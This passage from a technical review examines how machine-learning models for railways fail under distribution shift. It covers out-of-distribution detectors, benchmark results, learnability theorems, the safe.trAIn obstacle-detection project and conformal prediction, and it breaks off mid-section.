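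Some changes to the input do not cause reversion. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to deceive a classifier produced stronger signals inside the network than normal images did. They also found that a network that estimated people's ages gave higher ages as they added speckled noise to the photographs. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Glare on a railway signal might similarly strengthen whatever pattern a model uses to recognise a lit lamp. Kang and colleagues cannot yet fully explain when reversion occurs, so engineers need to test each kind of change.

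They also show how to make reversion useful. They trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant choice is to decline. The model declined more often as inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never declined and received less reward on unfamiliar inputs.

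For a fault detector, the penalties would have to reflect how rare faults are. Suppose that 3 per cent of movements are faulty and that reporting "healthy" scores 1 if correct and −4 if wrong, while requesting an inspection scores 0. Always reporting "healthy" then scores 0.85 on average, so a model that reverts will keep reporting "healthy". If the penalty is −100, the average is −2.03 and the model will request an inspection. It will also request more inspections of familiar machines, because it should then report "healthy" only when the probability of being correct is above 99 per cent.

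### Equal on the test data, different in operation

The 4-second and 6-second thresholds work equally well on the old machine, so its data gives no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test performance. The model it returns may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

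One of their experiments closely resembles a change of camera on a train. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test images. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but sampling error alone would produce such a difference in variation less than 1 per cent of the time.

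D'Amour and colleagues also compared two of the copies in detail. The relation between predicted risk and actual disease was nearly the same for both on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different on the fifth. A hospital that had tested both copies only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

A model can also fail because its training data contain a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with a different random seed would probably produce the same fault. A railway equivalent would be a test bench whose supply voltage happened to be lower whenever engineers simulated an obstruction.

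These two causes call for different checks. If several copies disagree about recordings from a new machine, at least one is wrong, and engineers can discover this without labels. If they agree, they may all be relying on the same misleading clue. Underspecification also affects routine retraining, because a copy retrained on the same data can match the old one on every standard test but handle the new machine differently. The railway would therefore need to repeat its tests on that machine.

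### Predicting operating accuracy from test accuracy

Measured results are often more regular than the bound or these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches values near 0 and 100 per cent. For most shifts, the models lay close to a straight line, whatever their design, size or amount of training data. In nine of the ten main comparisons, the line accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation between models.

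The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, meaning that models are less accurate on shifted data than on familiar data. As a hypothetical example, a shift might lower every model's accuracy by 0.5 on the stretched scale. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data would then have 87 per cent on shifted data, and one with 99 per cent would have 97. The model that was better on familiar data would still be the better choice, but its error rate would more than triple.

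The pattern was weaker in some cases that resemble railway changes. One comparison used images from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations, where angle, lighting and background differed. Among models trained only on the wildlife images, the line explained only 54 per cent of the variation. Another comparison used tissue samples from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A new make of railway sensor is probably more like the new hospital than like the shifts where the line fitted well.

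Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that improving accuracy on familiar data can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. In those cases, engineers who keep only the model with the best ordinary test score will discard the one that would have worked best in operation.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified wrong labels combined with irrelevant features as one sufficient cause of a model doing well on familiar data but poorly on new data. For example, if staff have labelled some worn machines "healthy", a model can fit those recordings only by using details unrelated to wear. These details may do little harm on familiar machines but mislead the model on new ones. Maintenance records are likely to contain such errors, so a railway has some reason to expect this problem.

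Even where models' accuracy in operation has a linear relationship with their accuracy on familiar data, finding that line normally requires labelled data from operation. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed estimating it from how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that agreement ranked models well on two shifted image collections, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. A good ranking helps engineers choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the best one is accurate enough. Agreement can also be high because the models rely on the same misleading clue.

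### Whether broad pretraining brings new conditions inside the support

Engineers might avoid many of these problems by starting with a model trained on a vast and varied dataset. New railway conditions might then fall within its training support, and a small amount of railway data would be enough to adapt it.

Early evidence on pretraining was mixed. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet photographs changed the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data for wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, and did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks trained only on ImageNet with others pretrained on a much larger collection. They measured how often two copies of a network gave different answers, first on ImageNet test images and then on ObjectNet, whose photographs show some of the same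 categories but were collected differently.

| Network | Disagreement on ImageNet, shared categories | Disagreement on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| Pretrained on the larger collection | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Pretraining halved the disagreement on ObjectNet but reduced it even more on familiar images, so the pretrained networks' disagreement was still much higher on ObjectNet.

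Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have since used so much more training data that it is hard to say which tests are new to them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined CLIP, an early model that matches images to captions. CLIP does well on standard tests of unfamiliar conditions, but the paper suggests that CLIP's training data may have included test images. It also found that the conditions in those tests differ less from each other than researchers had assumed.

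Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models. They therefore looked for common objects that a model may have learned poorly because the objects are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. All ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these objects. The benchmark does not measure how often such failures occur in normal use, because Lin and colleagues chose images that other models had matched poorly with their labels. The results for marginal objects are relevant to railways, since a distant signal beside a busy station can be a very small part of the picture.

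Two railway tests from 2026 gave quite different results. *RailVQA* used multiple-choice questions about short videos from a train's viewpoint. It tested two general models, each with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), without further railway training. It also tested them with a small object detector, first a standard one and then one trained on railway images.

| Model | Alone | With a standard detector | With a railway-trained detector |
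|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 67.2% | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.4% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

Qwen3-VL's score without any railway training supports broad pretraining. However, another Qwen model generated the questions and their original answers, which may have favoured Qwen3-VL, although people checked all the video questions. General training can also mislead. Both models did worse with a detector that couldn't recognise railway objects, and railway training reversed the loss.

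The paper also describes a bicycle lying on a rail. The small detector reported no objects in 20 consecutive frames, but the large model recognised the bicycle and the danger. Bicycles are common in photographs, so broad pretraining should help in this kind of case. But the prompt automatically given to the large model included an instruction to ignore the detector and listed bicycles among the obstacles the detector often misses, so the example is weaker evidence than it first appears.

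*CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Models had to classify each marked person, animal or object as on the track, on the ballast or outside the railway, and choose from three answers to each of two further questions, about its movement and the threat it posed. General models did poorly, but further training on railway examples improved their results significantly. *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026) likewise found that further training helped vision-language models estimate accident risk at level crossings.

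Unfamiliar scenery probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *RailVQA* also asked about still images, most of them from the RailSem19 dataset. Without railway training, InternVL3.5 answered 78.1 per cent of those multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen3-VL 85.2 per cent. Tian and colleagues also took more than half of their images from RailSem19. They pasted objects cut from other photographs into these scenes, which may have confused the models, but the questions probably mattered too. A model's training may have included enough pictures of people near railways to put such images inside its support, but few examples of judging whether a person is standing on the ballast or just beyond it.

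Both tests used open models, and the strongest models now available would probably score higher. But even their training data can't include a signal design that enters service after the data was collected, although it may include similar designs. Pretraining on web images also does little to help a model that reads motor currents. Few recordings of these currents are public, so railways would have to pool their own to build a comparably broad collection.

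## Detecting a single unfamiliar input

A model's confidence is unreliable on new equipment, so engineers can add a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the model's output, while others use its internal features, the input itself or the disagreement between several models. Each kind misses different unfamiliar inputs. Because they all score one input at a time, they can also miss a gradual change that only a test on many inputs would reveal.

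### Scores from the model's output

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's confidence. If $p_k$ is the share the classifier gives to category $k$, the unfamiliarity score is

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Researchers call $\max_k p_k$ the maximum softmax probability. This detector needs no extra training or stored data, but it misses every unfamiliar input the classifier is confident about, as Hein and colleagues' network often was about house numbers.

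The energy score uses the raw scores $z_k$ before the classifier converts them into shares:

$$E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is an adjustable constant, often 1, and a low value of $E$ indicates an unfamiliar input. Converting the raw scores into shares discards their overall level, which the energy score keeps. For example, raw scores of 10, 4 and 3 give the same confidence as 5, −1 and −2, 99.7 per cent, but the energies are 10.0 and 5.0. The energy score can therefore detect a weak match that the softmax score misses. It fails when a change makes the raw scores larger. A motor current given in milliamperes instead of amperes could have a very high energy and would then be classed as extremely familiar.

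### Distances between features

A network's later layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and a detector can measure how far these lie from the features of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this for each category and takes the smallest result:

$$M(x) = \min_k\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of category $k$'s features in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, $M$ is the sum of the squared distances from the average, each measured in standard deviations. The method needs labelled training data and works best if each category forms a single oval cloud. If green filament lamps and green LEDs form two separate clouds, their average lies in the empty space between them, and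 an unfamiliar input that lands there gets a low $M$, as a familiar one would.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption. It measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example,

$$N(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

but has to store the training features and search them for every new input. It can also raise false alarms about familiar inputs that were rare in training, because they have few neighbours.

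Both methods miss a change that the features do not record. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network trained only to tell its categories apart may lack the features that would reveal something new. If every signal in the training data has the same housing, the housing does not help to tell the categories apart, so the network may not learn anything about it.

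### A new signal head

Suppose a classifier distinguishes red, yellow and green signals, which are equally common. One of its features is hue, which averages 0 for red, 4 for yellow and 8 for green. Another is the shape of the lit area, which averages 0 because all the training lamps are round. Within each category, both features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's raw score for each category is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{hue} - \text{average hue})^2$, so shape doesn't affect its answer.

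The railway then installs a signal head whose lamp is a ring of LEDs, and a train's camera takes two pictures of it.

| Picture | Hue | Shape | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, nearby | 8.2 | 6.0 | Green | 99.98% | 36.04 |
| Red, far away and overexposed | 3.6 | 0.3 | Yellow | 99.8% | 0.25 |

If engineers set the thresholds so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, the softmax detector flags an image when confidence is below about 80 per cent, and the Mahalanobis detector flags one when the score is above 5.99. The softmax detector accepts both pictures. The Mahalanobis detector flags the green signal because of its shape, although the classifier read it correctly. It accepts the red signal because the ring blurs into a disc from far away and the overexposed red looks orange.

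Reading red as yellow is a wrong-side failure, and neither detector flags it. The ring would become visible as the train approached, but by then the train might be too close to stop.

### Reconstruction, ensembles and example outliers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar inputs, so that it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

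$$R(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input. Training needs no labels, which suits railways with many recordings and few diagnoses. However, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, found that reconstruction error misses obstacles that are small or have the same colour as the background. A brown box between the rails changes few pixels by very much.

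Orglmeister and colleagues combine reconstruction with distance. Their detector treats an input as familiar only if its features lie near those of a known category and the network can reconstruct the input well.

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately, for example from different random starting values. The detector measures how much their answers differ:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_k \left(p_{jk} - \bar{p}_k\right)^2$$

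Here $p_{jk}$ is the share that model $j$ gives to category $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ is the average over all $m$ models. With five models, training and use take about five times as much computation. An ensemble misses inputs on which all its members make the same mistake, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading clue in the training data.

Engineers can also show the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training and reward it for being unsure about them. One common version minimises

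$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{familiar input}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x')\right)}_{\text{example outlier}}$$

averaged over the training data, where $y$ is the correct category of the familiar input $x$, $K$ is the number of categories and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers $x'$. The outlier term is smallest when the model spreads its confidence evenly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a different team from the one that studied reweighting, say that such methods perform much better than those without outliers, but that having outliers in advance is a strong assumption. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of outlier, as Hein and colleagues found with noise training.

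### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{unfamiliar}} > u_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{unfamiliar}} = u_{\text{familiar}})$$

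Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a railway has to choose a threshold. A more practical measure is the share of familiar inputs that cause false alarms when the threshold is set to detect 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Some papers use a similar name for the reverse measure, the share of unfamiliar inputs that go undetected when 95 per cent of familiar ones pass, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

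A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to detect 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs. The detector then wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs if its AUROC is 99 per cent, 29 per cent if it is 94 per cent, and 66 per cent if it is 81 per cent.

Even 5 per cent is a lot when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the detection rate is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $q$, then

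$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{q\,(1-\pi)}{r\,\pi}$$

If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the ratio of false alarms to true ones is $0.05 \times 0.9999 / (0.95 \times 0.0001)$, or about 526 to 1. Staff who checked every alarm would soon stop expecting to find anything. Reducing the ratio to 1 to 1 would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, or an AUROC of about 99.99 per cent on the same bell curves.

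The ratio of false to true alarms is much better just after a renewal. If a tenth of the signals on a line are new, the same detector raises about one false alarm for every two true ones. But the railway knows about those signals and could have tested the model on them beforehand.

### Consecutive video frames

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means 1,800 false alarms an hour. One remedy is to require five alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be $0.05^5$, or about one in 3.2 million, and this would happen roughly once every 89 hours.

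Consecutive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If glare or an odd shadow typically causes an alarm for four seconds, the 1,800 alarms come in 45 bursts of 40 frames. Each burst passes the five-frame rule, so the railway gets 45 false alarms an hour instead of one every few days. The rule still merges each burst into one alarm and removes isolated alarms caused by camera noise.

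Missed detections also come in runs. A train that has a new signal in view for 20 seconds records 200 frames of it, but a detector that misses the signal in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Engineers should therefore count separate signals or obstacles, not frames, when they estimate a detection rate. A test on 10,000 frames of 50 signals provides evidence about roughly 50 cases.

### Results for new kinds of object

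Orglmeister and colleagues, from Deutsche Bahn and the Technical University of Berlin, published one of the more recent comparisons in 2025. They tested their own detector on the OpenOOD benchmark and took the other methods' figures from the earlier OpenOOD paper, so only the last row below is new. The scores are AUROC in per cent. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training images, and "far" ones don't.

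| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 94.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.5 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 80.8 | 98.0 |
| Largest raw score | 86.1 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble | 90.6 | 93.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Orglmeister and colleagues | 80.0 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 69.6 | 80.1 |

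The nearest-neighbour detector does best on ImageNet, scoring 98.0 per cent for far images but only 80.8 for near ones. On the bell-curve calculation, a score of 80.8 means that a detector set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images would also raise false alarms on about two-thirds of familiar ones. A new signal head resembles the old ones, so the near score is more relevant to a railway. Results also depend heavily on the data. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector is barely better than guessing for near images.

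On these public tests, the method outperformed earlier ones only on handwritten digits, where it scored 99.9 per cent for near images and 100 for far ones, although Orglmeister and colleagues state in their abstract that it outperforms earlier methods. It correctly classified only 48.8 per cent of the familiar CIFAR-100 images, compared with about 77 per cent for standard networks. The researchers suggest that classifying familiar images and detecting unfamiliar ones interfere with each other because both tasks use the same set of features.

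In all these tests, the unfamiliar images show new kinds of object. Railway operators also need to know how a detector responds to familiar objects in changed conditions, such as an ordinary signal in fog. An alarm is useful there if the fog makes the model unreliable but otherwise a nuisance, and the AUROC for new objects doesn't measure how well the detector distinguishes the two cases. Rail experiments provide some evidence about this.

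### Unknown obstacles on the track

Nobody can list in advance every object a driverless train might meet on the track, so Brucker and colleagues trained a network to recognise the track itself. Anything that lies where the track should be but doesn't look like track is a possible obstacle.

The network classifies each pixel using a patch only 21 pixels wide. A network that takes in a larger area can learn to classify everything between two rails as track, including obstacles. Its training data included 26,810 crops from RailSem19 images without obstacles, and about 1.28 million crops from ImageNet as examples of what isn't track, which is a form of training with example outliers.

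A second version uses a generative network to produce an obstacle-free picture of the same scene. Another network then marks where the original and generated pictures show different kinds of thing. This gives the detector some information about the whole scene.

Since no public dataset showed real obstacles on railways, Brucker and colleagues pasted objects from other photographs into 7,142 railway images, adjusting brightness and blur to make them fit in. The F1 score combines the share of reported obstacles that are actually present with the share of all obstacles that are found. An obstacle counts as found if the detector places its centre inside the correct box.

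| Method | AUROC over pixels | F1 for locating obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Small patches only | 0.926 | 0.863 |
| Best version with a generated picture | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| Standard network with a wide view | 0.817 | 0.535 |
| Autoencoder, structural similarity | 0.737 | 0.429 |
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.686 | 0.498 |

Restricting the view clearly helps with new objects, but changed conditions caused more trouble. The small-patch version flagged sand between the rails as an obstacle because no training image showed track like that. The best version with a generated picture coped better with rarely seen surroundings such as grassy track, but the generation failed when an obstacle covered too much of the image. Brucker and colleagues suggest that the small-patch version may be preferable for safety because it is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

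The method also needs the track's location in the image, which Brucker and colleagues assume comes from a map and the train's position. If the track layout changed and the map wasn't updated, the detector would check the wrong part of the image. The scores show that the method can separate pasted objects from track, but they don't measure how many false alarms it would raise per hour on an empty line or how well it would find real obstacles.

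Orglmeister and colleagues used recordings from a camera on a commuter train in normal operation. A program proposed objects and sorted them into people and trains, and annotators checked the results. The data contain 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of other things that the program had wrongly labelled as people or trains. These 5,001 images served as the unfamiliar inputs, so the detector's task was to catch the program's false detections. The researchers report that their method did better than earlier ones.

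The test set contained 30 per cent of the familiar images and all the unfamiliar ones, so about half of the test images were unfamiliar. This proportion affects the ratio of false to true alarms but not AUROC. In service, that ratio would depend on how often the first program makes mistakes.

### The safe.trAIn project

The German research project safe.trAIn investigated how to show that a driverless regional train can detect obstacles safely. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to *safe.trAIn*, the research organisation Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues. The project used public data such as RailSem19 and recordings from a railway test site.

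One of its monitors, PROWL, is a distance-based detector. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a presentation by a Siemens engineer, describes how it works. Engineers list the objects that belong to the train's operational design domain (ODD), and PROWL stores typical features, or prototypes, for each. The features come from a large pretrained model, so PROWL needs no further training for the railway. It treats anything in the image that doesn't match a prototype as unknown.

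In Zeller's examples, PROWL correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as unknown. The signal box was unknown only because it was not on the project's list of ODD objects, although signal boxes are common beside railways. Engineers can easily update the detector by adding a prototype, without retraining, but its alarms depend on how complete the list is. PROWL also flags familiar objects when their main features are hidden, as in Zeller's example of a person in an unusual pose. Such an alarm may still be useful, because the obstacle detector might also fail to recognise that person.

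The presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates for PROWL, but it sets a target for the whole obstacle-detection system of missing no more than 1 per cent of obstacles. If the obstacle detector alone missed 3 per cent, the monitors would have to catch at least two-thirds of these misses in time for the train to respond.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 concerns that a safety case for the train must address. The project found suitable methods for many of them, but it could not demonstrate a sufficient remedy for unreliability in corner cases. That would require a way to identify the corner cases within the operational design domain and a reliable out-of-distribution detector during operation.

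*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) treats OOD checking as one of several measures for compensating for a learned model's errors. Others include pairing the model with a conventional program, running different models in parallel and checking their results against maps. Combining measures would help most if they failed in different situations. For instance, a laser scanner can still detect a box the same colour as the ballast, which a camera-based detector might miss.

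### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Most detectors learn only from familiar data, and Fang and colleagues study when this can work. They call OOD detection learnable if some training procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows. The procedure must improve at the same rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and for any share of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody knows that share in advance.

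Under their first impossibility theorem, detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar distribution can be any distribution, including one that overlaps with the familiar one, and if at least two of the candidate detectors disagree about some input.

Suppose that images of old and new signal heads overlap, with 10 per cent of old-head images and 50 per cent of new-head images too blurred to tell apart. Flagging the blurred images as unfamiliar causes false alarms for 10 per cent of old-head images, while accepting them misses 50 per cent of new-head images. If the aim is to minimise errors, flagging is better only when new heads make up more than a sixth of all images. No procedure can always choose correctly, because the training data contain only old heads and are the same whatever that share is.

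A further theorem rules out overlap and still reaches a negative result. Its premises are:

1. No input can come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution.
2. For every possible input, at least one candidate detector would flag it.
3. The set of candidates has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from the previous section.
4. There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a candidate can accept as familiar.

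Under these premises, no training procedure works for all separated pairs of distributions. Neural networks normally satisfy the second and third premises, and continuous measurements satisfy the fourth. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough data will lead to a nearly optimal model. Here it contributes to the failure, because unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the familiar ones, and a set of detectors with limited flexibility does not include a suitable one for every pattern of gaps. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

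The theorem no longer applies if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues show that detection with a large enough network is then learnable for separated distributions. The number of possible digital images is finite, but the guarantee is of little practical use. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has about $10^{29{,}592}$ possible versions. A detector that has to allow for unfamiliar inputs anywhere among them can safely accept only those it has already seen.

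A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more useful. If this distance is greater than some fixed $\tau$ and the space of inputs is bounded and closed, nearest-neighbour detection becomes reliable with enough data. This is consistent with the high scores for far images in the benchmark. Fang and colleagues leave the question open for near images, because they may overlap with the familiar ones.

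They also consider the case where the familiar data can follow only finitely many distributions and the input space is bounded. They find that detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, a single candidate comes as close as desired to the best possible result on familiar inputs and on every type of unfamiliar input at once. A railway might meet this condition if a few features separate its own equipment from everything else, but it can't check the condition against equipment that nobody has designed yet.

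### The 2025 refinement

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform, which turns several negative results into positive ones. Uniform learnability requires a number of examples that engineers can fix in advance for any distribution in the class. Non-uniform learnability lets the procedure keep collecting examples until it has enough. It will eventually have enough, but nobody can know beforehand how many it will need.

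| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable without a fixed number of examples | Learnable with a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar density changes gradually, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
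| Familiar region is convex and its data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result for gradually changing densities matters most for railways, because it holds even when unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones. If unfamiliar inputs can't be concentrated in a tiny area, few of them can be very near any training example, so a detector that accepts only inputs within a small ball around each example will accept few unfamiliar ones.

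The first row of the table is worse than Fang and colleagues expected, because they had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some candidate makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with simple candidates that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. No procedure can identify the excluded number from familiar examples. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ when a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar. If $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.009999 per cent, barely below the 0.01 per cent error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

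Even the positive results can require far too much data. When the distance $\tau$ is known, the detector accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example. If the familiar data evenly fill a ball of radius $5\tau$ in $d$ dimensions, covering the ball takes at least $5^d$ examples, which is 625 in four dimensions and about $8 \times 10^{69}$ in 100. For convex regions, the detector accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training data. In 100 dimensions, this approach would take trillions of examples, by the theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite.

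Practical detectors do much better than these worst cases. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as features that vary in only a few important ways. But a detector's success on a benchmark does not show that the next generation of equipment will have the same properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

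### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Railway operators need to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only an indirect sign of that. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects the model's wrong answers rather than how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 signal images are unfamiliar, and that the model misreads 20 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others. It makes 20 errors on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images, so it catches only 17 per cent of the errors, and 80 of its alarms are for images the model read correctly.

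*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors for road vehicles in the way this criticism suggests. It penalises a monitor that raises no alarm when the perception system makes an error, and notes that needless interventions make the system less available. However, it assumes that a separate monitor detects when the vehicle has left its operational design domain.

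That assumption suggests the best reply, which is that engineers have no error rate to judge for unfamiliar inputs, such as recordings from the type C point machine. Ordinary test data lets them judge only whether the model's error rate on familiar inputs is acceptable. An OOD detector limits the model's use to cases the test results cover. A monitor that learns to predict errors would be more useful within those cases, but it also learns from past examples and may fail on new equipment for the same reasons as the model.

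Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of OOD. Hodge and colleagues, in their survey for safety engineers at the University of York, also count inputs as OOD if the model has learned them badly despite having training data for them. By their definition, OOD detection covers many of the errors that the criticism is about, but a distance-based detector would usually miss them because the inputs lie close to training examples.

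The survey also includes OOD detection among the criteria for accepting software before a system enters service. For a railway, this could mean running the detector on recordings from a trial site and comparing its alarms with the model's errors. If the detector flags most of the errors and few of the correct answers, engineers have some reason to rely on it for that equipment.

Another approach is to check the model's answer directly. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) uses a case study from Thales in which a learned model reads signs for a locomotive during shunting, the movement of vehicles in a yard. A small conventional program then checks each sign the model reports. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes one such check, which looks for the sign's expected contours and rejects the report if they are missing. The check applies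 to familiar and unfamiliar images alike, and engineers can read its rules.

The contour check works only when the model reports a sign, so it can't help if the model overlooks one. For those cases, the 2024 paper adds a formal model of the train's steering system, which can block unsafe actions. A new sign design would still need new rules, because the program would reject a correct reading of a sign whose contours don't match its existing ones.

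## Error guarantees and tests for a change in the data

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each input separately and doesn't give an error rate for the model it protects. Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on how often a model is wrong. Drift tests compare a whole batch of new recordings with old ones, so they can reveal changes too small to notice in any single recording. Conformal prediction and drift tests both assume exchangeability, which new equipment often violates.

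### Exchangeability

Examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are images picked at random without replacement from a fixed collection, although each pick changes what is left. A year of motor current readings in date order is not exchangeable if the railway changed the motors in June.

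Each example gets a score, such as the size of the model's error on it. If the examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. With 99 old scores, the newest has a 10 per cent chance of being among the ten highest of the 100.

If old and new examples are exchangeable, a new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. Conformal prediction uses this fact to set a limit in advance. With 99 old scores, a new score has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding a limit set at the 90th smallest. A drift test uses the same fact after new scores arrive. If a third of them land in the top tenth, the new examples probably aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

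### Margins around French signals

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* applied the method to finding signals in images from the driver's cab, but not to reading their aspects. The images came from 41 videos, most of them filmed on different railway lines. The researchers used an existing detector with a low threshold to select frames at least five seconds apart, then marked every visible signal by hand. This gave 3,414 images with 3,508 signals.

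The version they used, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration images separate from the training images. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, it works as follows:

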